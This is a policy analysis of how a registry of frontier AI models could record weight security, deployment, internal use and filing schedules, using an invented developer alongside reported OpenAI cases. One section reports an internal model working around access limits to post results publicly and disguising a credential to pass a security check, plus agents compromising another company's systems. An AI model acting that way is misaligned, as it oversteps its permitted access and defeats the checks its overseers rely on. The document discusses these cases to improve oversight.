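Weights are attractive to thieves because training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins, and finds that attackers have already used the vast majority of them.

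Developers have five main kinds of defence:

- **Access control** limits which people and programs can reach the weights. A developer might require two employees to approve any unusual request.
- **Isolation** keeps the weights on dedicated machines with few outside connections. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the key.
- **Monitoring** records each use of the weights and alerts security staff to anything odd, such as a large transfer at night.
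- **Insider checks** include background checks on employees and contractors, and training in how to spot a suspicious colleague. The EU Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider that might copy its own weights, so developers must run models inside sandboxes, which restrict what they can reach.
- **Limits on copying** slow down the flow of data out of the machines that hold the weights.

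Slowing the flow of data works against weight theft because weights are large and a model's answers are small. If Lumen has 2 × 10^12 total parameters stored at two bytes each, its weights fill 4 terabytes. A thief could copy them in a little over an hour at one gigabyte per second, but would need 46 days at one megabyte per second, which gives security staff much longer to notice. The slower connection could still carry about 250,000 tokens of text per second to customers.

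Some thieves can do without the weights file, and RAND's list includes distillation and other ways to reproduce a model from its answers. Others may want the developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says these are spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. It proposes a separate set of five security levels for them. A field about weights would miss the theft of methods, although the 2024 design partly covers it by asking how developers protect source code and training data.

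### RAND's five security levels

Because no single measure stops every kind of theft, RAND bases its levels on the attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders |
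| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND also gives a benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum measures a system would need. The SL2 benchmark is mostly good ordinary practice, such as storing weights only on servers and hiring outsiders to review security. It doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, authorized staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the developer needs two independent layers of security. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

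The levels are less precise than they look. A developer that claims SL3 might mean that it has taken every measure on RAND's list, or that it believes it could stop a criminal syndicate, and neither guarantees the other. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so meeting them does not certify that a developer is secure.

Claims about the top two levels are also the hardest to assess. The 32 experts who helped RAND develop its levels agreed much less about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, sets requirements for data centres at the highest level, but it is only a first revision.

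### How current rules and developers use levels

The EU Code lets each developer choose its level of protection by setting a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. A goal that covered well-organized criminals and insiders would be close to SL3, but the Code doesn't set SL3 or any other level as a minimum.

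The Code lists specific measures, such as encryption and regular checks on who has access. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in the Model Report it gives the AI Office. The report must also explain how the developer's security meets its goal and how closely it follows guidance such as RAND's. The office therefore gets a description of the developer's security and a list of departures from the Code's measures, but not necessarily a security level.

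These duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Lumen could therefore lose its protection under the Code when another company publishes a stronger model. This makes sense if the public model is better at everything, but if Lumen were still better at hacking, thieves would still have a reason to steal it. An entry should name the public model that the developer relies on for this exemption.

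Some developers use their own levels. McKernon and colleagues mention the security levels in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as an alternative to RAND's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under "ASL-3", the third of its AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but Anthropic's levels also cover safeguards against misuse by customers. A registry should choose one scale so that officials can compare companies, and let developers add their own label beside it.

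New York requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they secure "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders, but it doesn't require a specific level of security. California requires the same framework. New York permits redactions, which may leave the published version vague.

New York's disclosure statement has no field for compute location or weight security either, though DIGIT could ask for both.

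### Three ways to fill in the security field

Northlight could describe its security in words:

> Northlight encrypts Lumen's weights, gives access only to staff who need it, and monitors its systems at all hours. It follows industry best practice.

A regulator learns little from this entry except that Northlight has thought about security. The entry doesn't give the number of staff who need access, which might be 12 or 400, or name the attackers that Northlight expects to stop. Almost any developer could file the same words. The 2024 design would start with a description like this, but it also calls for governments to adopt a standard framework for judging security.

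Northlight could instead claim a level:

> Northlight protects Lumen's weights at RAND SL3.

This is shorter and more useful. The regulator now knows that Northlight expects to stop criminals and dishonest employees but doesn't claim it can stop a foreign intelligence agency. If Lumen turns out to be very good at designing weapons, the regulator can ask whether SL3 is enough. But the regulator has only Northlight's word for the claim, and can't tell whether it covers Cirrus's servers.

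In the third version, Northlight adds the results of an outside test and a list of exceptions. Dunlin is an invented security firm.

| Field | Northlight's answer |
|---|---|
| Level claimed | SL3 for training and storage, SL2 for customer service |
| Benchmark | RAND, 2024 |
| Tester and dates | Dunlin, 11 January to 5 February 2027 |
| Tester's access | Design documents, source code and one ordinary staff account |
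| Result | Dunlin took over an engineer's account but couldn't get the second approval needed to reach the weights |
| Exceptions | 14 people can read the weights directly, until 30 June 2027; nobody searches one site for unauthorized devices |
| Changes since the test | One new storage site, from 20 February 2027 |

A regulator can use this entry to check in July whether the 14 people still have direct access, and to ask when Dunlin will test the new site. The entry also shows that the servers that answer customers' questions hold the same weights as the storage site but with weaker protection, which the single claim of SL3 concealed. Because a thief could steal the weights from those servers instead, Lumen as a whole is only at SL2, and Northlight can't claim to stop a dishonest employee.

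Even a good result is limited evidence, because Dunlin had four weeks and a state might spend years on an important target. RAND reports that most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. An outside test is therefore much better evidence for SL2 or SL3 than for SL4 or SL5. For the higher levels, officials would have to rely more on the system's design, such as whether the hardware can send data out quickly.

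The third version is the most useful of the three to a regulator, but also to a thief, who could start by targeting the 14 people. Northlight should therefore describe each exception by type and deadline, without naming employees, sites or software. It should keep Dunlin's full report at its own office, where officials can read it.

Kolt and colleagues would let other developers and outside experts see the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, but not the locations of data centres. This seems backwards for flaws that the developer hasn't fixed, since an unfixed flaw can help a thief more than an address that is already on a public map. Once the developer has fixed a flaw, sharing it does much less harm and can help other companies find the same mistake.

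Security levels carry a smaller risk. A public table of every developer's level would show thieves which developer is the weakest. Officials could avoid this by publishing only the number of developers at each level.

The entry should also record any theft or unauthorized access that the developer knows about or suspects. Kolt and colleagues ask for complete reports of breaches and leaks. The New York State Senate's text of the state's incident rule counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied Lumen's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone with them, that clause would not require Northlight to report the theft, even though officials would have the best chance of preventing harm at that point.

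## Deployment plans and internal use

A model's risks depend partly on who can use it and what they let it do. If Northlight offers Lumen as a chatbot that only answers questions, the main danger is that someone acts on a harmful answer. If Northlight also gives Lumen a web browser, a customer's passwords and a week to work alone, Lumen can do damage itself. The compute, data and weights are the same in both cases, so an entry needs a separate field for deployment. It could hold:

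- the release date, or a date for each stage of the release;
- who gets access, such as the public, paying customers or a group of testers;
- how they get it, whether through an app, an interface for other companies' software (an API) or downloadable weights;
- the permitted uses;
- the tools the model can operate, and how long it can work without a person's approval;
- the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests;
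- the expected number of users;
- how the developer will monitor the model after release;
- how the developer would withdraw it, including who decides and how long it takes.

Some of these fields are hard to fill in. Registries of medical devices and pesticides ask for a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. McKernon and colleagues would ask only for a few plain sentences on what the model does, any major alternative uses the developer found during development, and links to public documentation. Tools are also hard to list because API customers can connect a model to their own software. The developer could report only the tools it supplies and the limits it enforces. A range such as "1 million to 10 million users" would be more honest than a precise forecast.

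### New York's seven items

The New York State Senate's text requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain:

1. the developer's website;
2. a way for a person to contact the developer;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages it supports;
5. the types of output it produces, such as text or images;
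6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Large developers add their risk summaries, and California requires the same reports. Northlight could cover all seven items in a short paragraph. It wouldn't have to disclose who has access, whether they can download the weights, what tools Lumen can operate, how many people will use it, or how Northlight would monitor or withdraw it. The list would be more useful to a customer choosing a product than to an official judging a risk.

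The Act's definition of "deploy" also excludes making a model available to a third party if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Northlight could therefore give Lumen to fifty outside testers without publishing a report. If the testers also used Lumen for their ordinary work, the main purpose would be arguable.

### One model, several kinds of access

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in too many stages for a single release date to describe. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can, without human direction, find new flaws in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to exploit them. OpenAI therefore restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities more tightly than the rest of the model.

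| Group | Access to Astra | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha testers | Full cybersecurity abilities | First |
| Approved defenders in Daybreak Blue | Advanced cybersecurity work for defence | After the alpha testers |
| Selected organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme | Early access to the model | From 3 September |
| Paying ChatGPT users and API customers | The model with its ordinary safeguards | "In the coming days" after 3 September |
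| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk | The model, with a broader range of cybersecurity requests refused | No separate date |

The dates for the general release come from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also offered Astra through the cloud services Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock. Daybreak Blue is one of two access tiers for cybersecurity defenders that OpenAI introduced in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes Daybreak Blue's safeguards as "tailored to authorized defensive security work".

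An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the alpha testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. A registry could record the number and type of testers in its general entry and hold their names separately, since a list of people with access to a powerful hacking tool would attract hackers.

Other fields also depend on the tier. OpenAI notes that some of its published hacking results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, so ordinary customers shouldn't expect to reproduce them. The safeguards also differ by product. If OpenAI's monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

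A registry should have a separate row for each kind of access, listing its dates, users, tools, safeguards and test results. Under New York's seven items, OpenAI could put all of Astra's users under one release date and describe differences in their access only as restrictions on use, or not at all.

### Why downloadable weights need their own field

A developer can undo almost any deployment decision, at least for future users, except the release of weights. Northlight could remove Lumen's weights from its website, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

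Publishing the weights also changes what the other deployment fields mean, because Northlight's filters and monitoring cover only the service it runs. Users can also remove safety training from their own copies. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers easily reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public, by fine-tuning it further.

The 2024 design would ask five questions about openness:

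- What licence covers the model, and may the public copy, modify, distribute or sublicense it?
- Can users get the weights?
- Can they get the training data?
- Can they get the source code, or the algorithms used for training?
- Can they get any of these for just part of the model?

Officials would then label the model closed-source if users had none of these components, open-weights if they had the weights but not the source code, and open-source if they had both. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 3 but not its training code or data. The answers are more useful than the labels because a model with public source code and secret weights fits none of the three, and publishing the training data as well as the weights doesn't change the label.

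People disagree about whether open models should face stricter rules. McKernon and colleagues argue that regulators may need to demand more evidence of safety before release, because no one can control the model afterwards. Supporters of open models reply that outsiders can examine them for flaws, and that publishing them stops a few companies from holding all the power. Officials need to know which models are open whether they want to exempt them or test them more thoroughly, so a registry can record whether a model is open without settling this argument.

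Timing matters more for this field than for any other. A developer should report a decision to publish weights before publishing them, because officials can do little with the information afterwards. The field should also cover weights that only approved researchers can download, since any of those researchers could pass on a copy.

### Monitoring after release

McKernon and colleagues propose that governments at first have developers report on their own monitoring, rather than monitor models directly. Developers would report which safety metrics they track, what levels trigger a response, what that response is (including when they would alert the government), and how they review these practices.

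For Lumen, Northlight might track the share of accounts used to ask for help with hacking. If the share exceeded 1 in 10,000 on any day, Northlight's security staff would review those accounts within four hours and suspend any used to attack a real system. Northlight would notify the government of each confirmed attack and reconsider this threshold every three months.

An official could use these answers to judge whether Northlight had a sensible plan, but not whether the plan worked. The share might have exceeded the limit every day for a month, and these answers wouldn't show it. A registry should also record how many times each measure reached its trigger and what the developer did in response. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that does its own monitoring could alter or withhold its findings. Problems would be harder to hide if officials could compare these numbers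 with incident reports and user complaints.

### Plans and facts

A developer's plans can change after it files them. If Northlight reports that it will release Lumen on 3 March, that can be honest when filed and wrong a week later, whereas anyone can check a report that the release has already happened. New York's transparency report mostly records facts rather than plans, because it is due only when the developer deploys the model. The proposed BIS rule would have gone further by covering what developers expected to do over the next six months. The EU Code's Model Report also covers plans to develop the model over the same period.

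Officials can use advance notice to arrange their own tests, or to warn hospitals and power companies that a model with new hacking abilities is coming. But plans change, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was delaying Astra after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A release date filed in July would probably have been wrong within weeks, and officials should have welcomed the delay.

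A registry could require a developer to file a release plan once it has taken a specific step towards release. A developer shouldn't have to file every idea that its staff discuss, because most come to nothing and some are valuable to competitors. But if it can wait until a plan is certain, officials will learn about the release from the news. Northlight would file its plan for Lumen once its managers had approved a release period or it had promised the model to a customer, whichever came first. It would give a range of dates and any conditions that Lumen still had to meet, such as passing a security test.

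How soon a developer must report a change of plan should depend on whether the change makes the deployment more or less cautious. If Northlight delays Lumen or offers it to fewer people, it can correct the plan at its next regular update. If it brings the release forward, removes a safeguard, gives Lumen more autonomy or decides to publish the weights, it should file the change before acting on it. The registry should keep the old plan so officials can see whether a developer regularly promises a small trial and then releases to everyone.

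New York's penalties would suit plans poorly. DIGIT can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in its disclosure statement. If DIGIT added plans to the statement, a developer might worry that a missed release date counted as false information. The Act protects reasonable, good-faith statements about catastrophic risk, but this protection doesn't cover the disclosure statement. DIGIT's rules should therefore make clear that a plan is false only if the developer didn't intend to follow it at the time of filing. Otherwise developers would have a reason to keep their plans vague.

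### What developers report about internal use

A developer's own employees aren't third parties, so letting all of them use a model doesn't count as deployment under New York law and doesn't require a transparency report. The Act doesn't define "third party", so it's unclear whether a parent company's staff are third parties.

New York and California each require large frontier developers to send the state a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. California's requirement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers in California file the summaries through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A California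 State Assembly analysis of the bill says lawmakers replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with these confidential summaries.

Neither law lists what a summary must contain, so a developer doesn't have to name the models, count the people using them or describe what the models can access. The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer can leave out smaller risks. Because the duty applies to "any assessment", a developer that made no assessment in a given period would have nothing to summarize.

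New York's framework rules partly close this last gap. A large developer must publish a description of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and it faces a penalty if it doesn't follow its own framework. But the developer decides how often to make the assessments, and if it commits to only one a year, there could be nothing new to report in three of the four quarters.

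### OpenAI's pause in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. Only some OpenAI staff could use it, and OpenAI was monitoring them. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics.

The model was also much more persistent than earlier models, which usually stopped when they met a restriction. In one internal test, it was told to share its results only on OpenAI's internal chat system, but it spent about an hour finding a way around the limits on outside access and then posted the results on a public website. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security check that had blocked it. OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had not caught this kind of behaviour.

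OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks. These are OpenAI's own judgements, and the replays could not reproduce the original situations exactly.

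A registry that began with public release would have recorded none of this. The 2024 design requires registration before public deployment, so a developer could use a model internally for a year before filing anything. Internal use can also have effects outside the company. OpenAI quickly took down the public post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest credited it. In a separate incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

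The state rules might not have covered the long-running model's behaviour either. New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The model that disguised the credential told its user what it was doing, so a lawyer could argue that it didn't deceive anyone. The Act also doesn't define "internal use", and a developer could argue that a test isn't a use. California's summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned the incidents in one.

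An internal-use field would be much more informative if it required:

- each model in internal use, released or not, and the date that use began;
- roughly how many employees use it, and whether it helps to build or test other models;
- its access to the internet, company code and credentials;
- the longest period it can work without a person checking;
- how the developer monitors it, and whether the monitor can stop it;
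- any serious incident or pause, and what the developer changed before resuming.

Developers create many intermediate versions of a model during training, and requiring entries for all of them would overwhelm the registry. New York's framework rules mention models that a developer uses "extensively internally", but an OpenAI model got around its restrictions while it was only in limited use. A better rule would require an entry once a model can act on live systems or reach the internet, even if only ten employees are using it.

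## When the first entry is due and how often it is renewed

A registry's rules must set a date for a model's first filing and a schedule for later ones. An early first filing gives officials time to prepare, but many of the answers are guesses. Waiting makes the answers more reliable, but by then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months.

### Four possible dates for the first filing

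Suppose Northlight approves its plan to train Lumen on 1 September 2026 and trains the model from 1 October to 10 December. Its staff start using Lumen heavily on 4 January 2027, and it releases Lumen on 3 March. If the training run uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations at a steady pace, it passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on 6 October and New York's threshold of 10^26 on 28 November.

| First filing | Date for Lumen | What Northlight knows | What it has to guess |
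|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | By 1 October | Its owners, the chips and site, the planned size and data | Final compute, abilities, release date |
| On crossing a compute threshold | 6 October (EU) or 28 November (New York) | Compute and data used so far | Compute for later fine-tuning, most test results |
| Before heavy internal use | By 4 January | Pre-training compute, location of the weights, early test results | Safeguards for customers, release date |
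| Before release | By 3 March | Compute, test results, safeguards, who will get access | Number of users, abilities that users will discover |

It makes more sense to apply a threshold to the training plan, so that a developer that expects to cross it files before training starts. The date on which the model crosses is not very useful, since it can come early or late in training. Lumen, for example, crosses the EU's threshold six days into a 70-day run, and New York's only 12 days before the end. The crossing date matters mainly when a developer didn't expect to cross, for example because it later decided to add reinforcement learning to a finished model.

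The proposed BIS rule would have covered plans for the next six months, but the amount of notice would have depended on when the developer made its plans. Northlight approved Lumen on 1 September, so the training run would first have appeared in the report for the quarter ending 30 September, one day before training began.

No rule in force ties a filing date to the start of heavy internal use. New York's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk come closest, but they are filed afterwards. According to National Law Review, the state's guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. If Northlight assessed the risk before heavy internal use of Lumen began on 4 January and included the assessment in its January-to-March summary, the state might not see it until 30 April, 116 days after that use began.

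### What the EU and New York require

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the legal condition for systemic risk or after "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*, text as consolidated to 27 July 2026). Northlight knew on 1 September that Lumen would pass the threshold. If it planned to sell Lumen in the EU, it should have notified the Commission by 15 September, 169 days before release.

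The Act's definitions weaken this early deadline. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the definitions exclude models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and define a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The privacy association IAPP concludes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

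The deadline would mean little if it never applied before release, so the most sensible reading is probably that a developer must give early notice of a model it intends to sell in the EU, but not of one it intends to keep for itself. A developer that hasn't decided can argue that it should wait to give notice.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also finalize their safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Code. They then have five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If Northlight notified the Commission on 15 September, the office would have the framework by 20 October.

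The company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office would therefore have a forecast of dangerous abilities more than four months before Lumen's release, although Northlight wouldn't have to provide the test results until it filed its Model Report in March.

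New York's first filing is in a sense the earliest, because the New York State Senate's text requires the disclosure statement before development starts. But the statement covers only the company, so after filing it, Northlight could train three more models without telling the state they existed.

A growing company might also miss this deadline by accident. New York's revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a developer that earned $520 million in 2027 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The Act gives it no extra time to file, even though it might not have finished calculating its 2027 revenue. DIGIT could solve this by setting a short grace period in its rules.

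### Why the 2024 design waits for public release

McKernon and colleagues would require registration before members of the public get access to a model, directly or through an API. They give three main reasons:

- Release greatly increases the potential for harm, because outsiders can attack the model or use it in ways the developer didn't foresee.
- By release, the developer can report test results and fine-tuning compute accurately.
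- Developers make many versions that they never release, and filing an entry for each would frustrate researchers who are trying out new designs.

The last two are good reasons to delay a complete entry, but not to leave officials unaware that a model exists. A developer could first file a short notice, with uncertain answers marked as estimates. It wouldn't need to file anything for small experiments that stayed well below the compute threshold.

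The designers' own examples also support an earlier date. In the United States, companies must register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture, and nuclear facilities undergo review from the design phase onwards. The designers believe these rules share the principle that registration comes before a product can harm the public. They also acknowledge that an AI model could do harm before release if its developer lost control of it during testing or someone leaked its weights. In the long term, they want governments to have information about models during development, but they think this would require much more public infrastructure and cooperation from developers.

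Their principle now supports registration before release, since OpenAI's long-running model affected outsiders while only some OpenAI staff could use it.

The date of "public release" is also unclear when a developer releases a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A registry could avoid this problem by requiring a complete entry before anyone outside the developer gets access, other than evaluators who only test the model.

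### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The 2024 design would not have required OpenAI to register the model before release, so shelving it would have removed the registration deadline. The twice-yearly updates wouldn't have helped, because developers use them to check existing entries.

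The other rules might have covered GPT-6.1, but none certainly would have. In the EU, coverage would have depended on whether OpenAI intended to sell the model there and whether it counted as a new model or a version of GPT-6 Astra. California's confidential summary for July to September might have mentioned the model if OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk of using it internally. The BIS rule would probably have covered the training run if it used more than 10^26 operations, but not necessarily if OpenAI had lightly retrained an existing model.

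A registry entry for GPT-6.1 Astra would still be useful to officials, although a defender of the 2024 design could argue that none was needed because OpenAI tested the model, found a problem and kept it from the public. OpenAI may still have the weights, which someone could steal, and it could let its staff use the model or release a corrected version later. Officials would also want to know whether other companies' models had the same fault. Without an entry, they would depend on press reports to know what to ask.

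If release is the only trigger for registration, the registry will never include any model that its developer considers too dangerous to release.

A better system would have three stages. First, the developer would file a short notice before any training run it expected to cross the threshold, giving a working name, the planned compute and the site. It would then add test results and security details before the model could act on live systems or reach the internet. Finally, it would complete the entry before release. For Lumen, the filings would be due by 1 October, 4 January and 3 March.

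### How often developers must renew

After the first filing, existing and proposed rules use intervals from three months to two years.

| Interval | Rule | What the developer renews |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | BIS proposal, never in force | Report on activities in the past quarter and plans for the next six months |
| Three months | New York and California | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless the developer and the state agree another schedule |
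| Six months | 2024 design | Every entry, to confirm or correct it |
| Six months | EU Code | Model Report, for the developer's most capable models |
| Six months | EU training-data summary | The summary, if further training changes its content |
| One year | New York | Review of the safety framework |
| One year | EU Code | Assessment of whether the framework is adequate and the company follows it |
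| Two years | New York | Disclosure statement, or sooner if ownership of the model or a reported fact changes |

McKernon and colleagues chose renewal every six months as a compromise. They argue that unconditional quarterly filing would put constant pressure on developers and probably reveal little extra about safety, while an entry renewed once a year or less often would be out of date by the time it was renewed.

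They also limit how long an entry for a model family can last, since better methods could make a model trained in 2030 far more capable than one trained in 2027 with the same size, compute and data. A version released more than two years after the family's registration would have to be registered under a new family. Elsewhere, they suggest requiring a complete submission for a version released after three years. This rule seems to have no effect, because the two-year limit would already put any such version in a new family.

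The EU's six-month rule has three exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as an approved reference model, or if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.

The exception for an upcoming release lets a developer skip an update, but the Code's text doesn't give a new deadline if the developer then shelves the release. Suppose Northlight owes an update for Lumen on 20 September 2027 but skips it because it plans to release a stronger model on 10 October. If it then shelves the stronger model, Lumen is still one of its best models and the last report on it is more than six months old. The AI Office could reasonably treat the skipped update as due on the day Northlight shelves the new model.

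The six-month rule also applies only to models "amongst" a developer's most capable, so an older model can drop out of the cycle even if it has 50 million users. The developer must still update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, but this depends on the developer noticing the problem.

### Deadlines after an event

Other deadlines run from a specific event. The shortest are New York's 24 and 72 hours for reporting incidents. Under the EU Code, a developer must give the AI Office an updated Model Report within five business days of confirming the update. California allows 15 days to report a critical incident, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The longest is New York's 30 days for publishing a changed safety framework.

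The EU's five business days start when the developer confirms the update, not when it discovers the problem, so the deadline is less demanding than it looks. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update. Suppose Northlight learns on 6 September 2027 that users can easily get around Lumen's safeguards, and takes six weeks to reassess the risks. It confirms the new report on 18 October and has until 25 October to send it, 49 days after the discovery. The AI Office can allow another 15 business days, as it can for a first report.

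The Code is much stricter about changes a developer makes on purpose. If Northlight gives Lumen a new tool that materially changes what Lumen can do, Northlight must complete the assessment and the update before customers get the tool. This deadline is workable because Northlight controls when it releases the tool, which it can't do for the discovery of a way around its safeguards.

New York's Act requires a developer to renew its disclosure statement "whenever" one of the listed triggers occurs, but doesn't say within how many days. Read literally, the Act makes the renewal due at once. A developer that took a week to report a new office address might owe a penalty of $1,000 a day, although DIGIT would first have to hold a hearing. A fixed 30-day period for routine facts would be fairer and easier to enforce.

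### OpenAI's releases on four schedules

A registry that relied on regular filings alone could miss several releases between filings. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, followed in 2026 by the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Suppose that each schedule has a filing date on 31 December 2025, and that on each filing date OpenAI reports every model released by then. The table gives the number of days between each release and the first filing that would include it.

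| Filing interval | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average | Models missing on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 20 | 54 | 68 | 27 | 42 | 0 |
| Six months | 20 | 145 | 68 | 119 | 88 | 1 |
| One year | 20 | 329 | 252 | 119 | 180 | 3 |
| Two years | 20 | 694 | 617 | 484 | 454 | 3 |

With yearly filing, a registry would still have listed GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's newest model in early December 2026, three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. It would also have missed other models OpenAI released in this period, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

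Quarterly filing is much better, but GPT-5.5 would still have been missing from the registry for 68 days. If OpenAI had 30 days after the end of each quarter to file, as New York allows for internal-use summaries, the gap could have been 98 days. An official who received a report in June of an attack involving GPT-5.5 would have found no entry for it.

Filing more often is an inefficient way to close these gaps. If releases are spread evenly through the year, the average delay is about half the filing interval, so monthly filing would still leave new models unregistered for about 15 days on average. Requiring an entry before release would eliminate the delay for all four models with only four filings over nine months.

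The EU's six-month deadline might rarely have mattered for these models. The four releases were 56, 77 and 133 days apart, so OpenAI would have had to produce a new Model Report for each release before the previous model's report was six months old. The deadline matters more for a developer that releases one strong model and keeps it on sale for two years.

### Combining a clock with triggers

Regular filings are still useful because developers can miss or ignore a trigger. Northlight's security team might relax the controls on an old model without telling the lawyers who look after its entry. Several small changes, none of which required a filing, might add up to a large one. And if Northlight files nothing for a year, officials can't tell whether nothing has changed or someone forgot. A senior employee who has to confirm every six months that an entry is still correct has a reason to check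 it.

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of medical trials, requires both regular updates and updates when certain facts change. Under 42 CFR 11.64, the person responsible for a trial must generally update its record at least once every 12 months, and within 30 days of certain changes, such as whether the trial is still recruiting patients. Anyone who suspends, terminates or withdraws a trial must also explain why in the same update.

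An AI registry could adopt the rule about stopped trials almost word for word. A developer that paused or shelved a registered model would have 30 days to change the model's status and give the reason. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra by late October 2026, if the registry already had an entry for the model. A developer might answer "commercial reasons", so the form should include a separate question about whether a safety or security test contributed to the decision.

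The 30-day period is fine for reporting a new address or a shelved model, since neither makes the public less safe. But a developer should report a decision to remove a safeguard or publish the weights before acting on it. Six months is a better interval than a year for confirming the whole entry, because three of the four OpenAI models above came out within a single year.

Northlight would therefore file three times before Lumen's release, confirm the entry every six months afterwards, and make an extra filing whenever a listed event occurred. If nothing about Lumen had changed, the confirmation could be a single signed sentence.

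## When a changed model needs a new or updated entry

Usually, though, something about Lumen will have changed. If Northlight had to fill in every field again after each change, officials would struggle to find the filings that matter. But without any updates, the entry would soon describe a model that is no longer in use.

There are three rival tests for whether a change to a model is significant. McKernon and colleagues would require a complete submission when a version exceeds the best in its family by 20%. The European Commission asks whether a company that modifies someone else's model has used more than a third of the original model's training compute. California and New York ask whether the developer has "substantially modified" the model, and leave large developers to explain how they decide.

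### Model families and the 20% test

McKernon and colleagues borrow the idea of a model family from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a company register a drug once for all its dose strengths, but requires a separate registration if the drug enters the body in a different way. The comparison is imperfect because doubling a dose doesn't change the drug, but a model twice the size may be able to do things that the smaller one can't.

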